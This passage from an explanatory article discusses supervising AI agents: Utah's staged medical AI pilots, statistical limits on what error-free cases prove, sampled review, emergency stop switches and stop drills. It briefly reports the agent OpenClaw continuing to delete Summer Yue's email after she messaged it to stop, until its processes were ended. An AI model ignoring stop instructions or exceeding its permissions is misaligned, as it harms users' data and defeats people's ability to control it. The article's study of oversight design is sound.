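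To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the app must not have missed any "hard stop", a case it should have sent straight to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

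Other companies could copy several features of this design. The minimum periods give side effects time to appear. Nolla can't relax supervision until the state agrees. Inside a company, the final say could go to someone other than the manager whose costs would fall. Nolla also started with a task where a mistake usually causes redness or peeling and the patient can stop using the cream.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, collects evidence separately for each class of drug. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in a class before the system can renew those drugs on its own, and they check roughly 10% after that. Similarly, an agent's good record on €20 refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle one for €2,000.

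### What 100 good cases prove

Suppose all 100 prescriptions in the first stage are correct. An app that makes a mistake in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of getting all 100 right, and an app with a 3% error rate would have about a 5% chance. So 100 correct prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. That is 1.2% for Doctronic's 250 renewals and 0.6% for 500 cases. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. These limits assume that the reviewers notice every error and that later cases resemble the earlier ones.

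The evidence is even weaker for hard stops, because only some patients have one. If ten of the first 100 patients shouldn't get the drug and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Likewise, a company needs many dangerous cases to test whether its agent hands them over to a person, and it may have to invent them.

Fadul told KSL that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That could be much stronger evidence than the first 100 patients, but KSL's report gives no error rate. The test cases also may not include the blurred photographs and incomplete medical histories of real patients.

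The 95% target also needs to be compared with how often physicians agree with each other. Agreeing with the app on 95% of acne cases is impressive if two physicians agree on 90%, but poor if they agree on 99%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often people disagree with each other. It also asks for the date of each move to a new stage and the results that justified it. The minimum items don't include handover rates, though these would help outsiders see whether the AI sends difficult cases to people.

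In the third stage, rare errors become harder to find. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a serious mistake. A 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Reviewing every reported side effect improves those odds, but it won't reveal cases where a patient got a harmless but ineffective cream and never complained.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The advocacy group is right that relaxed review will catch fewer mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake can do, so the case for reviewing only a sample is much stronger for acne cream than for psychiatric medicine. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, goes further and doubts that AI can meet the standard required to practise medicine alone.

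The dispute is also about who sets the conditions. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about Doctronic's pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot. Nolla met with the board before its own launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

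### Who can stop the agent

An agent still needs an off switch that someone is allowed to use, however good its record. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and make sure that an authorised person can always pause it or shut it down mid-task (NDTV, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*).

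The way to stop an agent must not depend on the model recognising its own mistake, as Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw by messaging it, and the agent kept deleting email until Yue ended its processes. Nadella also wants permissions kept outside the model's control. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design does this with a fixed program that checks every request for wider permissions against limits set beforehand. The software coordinating the agents can request more freedom within those limits but can't change them, so an agent can't relax its own supervision.

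Microsoft supplies AI infrastructure to other companies, so it may profit from the controls Nadella recommends. His argument is still sound, but it doesn't specify who is authorised to intervene at 3 a.m. or how quickly they must act. OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop a training run in September but took about two and a half hours to do it.

People may hesitate less to intervene if they can stop only part of the work. An engineer who can block one tool or pause a single agent can respond to a doubtful alert without stopping all of the night's orders.

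A stop drill should time the response and interrupt a real job halfway through. If the agent is stopped after updating 110 of 200 test pages, the team can check whether it can identify those 110 pages, whether any subagents are still running, and whether a scheduler restarts the job ten minutes later. Someone other than the agent's owner should run the drill using only the written instructions.

### When to tighten supervision again

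An agent's good record is evidence about the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and data that produced it. If the company replaces the model, 3,000 cases without an error under the old one are only weak evidence about the new one. Rerunning old cases, as Aaron Levie of Box recommends, is a quick first check, and 300 without an error would suggest an error rate below about 1% on work of that kind. The company could then go back to having a person approve the first live cases in advance, particularly the expensive ones.

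Other changes justify the same caution, such as a new payment tool, customers in another country, or a revised refund policy. An agent with a lasting memory can also change its behavior when nothing around it changes, because it may store a mistaken exception and start applying it to everyone.

A sudden fall in escalations also deserves attention. If escalations drop from 240 a night to 24 after an update, the new model may be handling the other cases correctly, or it may be failing to escalate cases that need a person. Before the company reassigns its reviewers, someone should read a sample of the kinds of case that the old model used to escalate.

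It helps to decide in advance what would trigger tighter supervision, while nobody is under pressure to defend the agent. Suppose a company reviews 100 random cases a month and returns to full review if it finds two or more errors. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would trigger full review 96% of the time, but one with an acceptable rate of 1% would also trigger it about one month in four. Raising the threshold to four errors cuts the false alarms to about 2% but misses the worse agent in roughly a quarter of months. That might be acceptable for an agent that drafts product descriptions, but a company whose agent pays suppliers should probably keep the lower threshold and accept the extra reviews. A single serious error, such as a payment to the wrong account, should be enough to trigger full review.

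Tightening supervision can also mean giving the agent less to do. After the licensing board's protest, Utah kept Doctronic's pilot but removed two drugs from its list. A company could let a refund agent continue with small refunds while people handle the large ones until someone finds out what went wrong.
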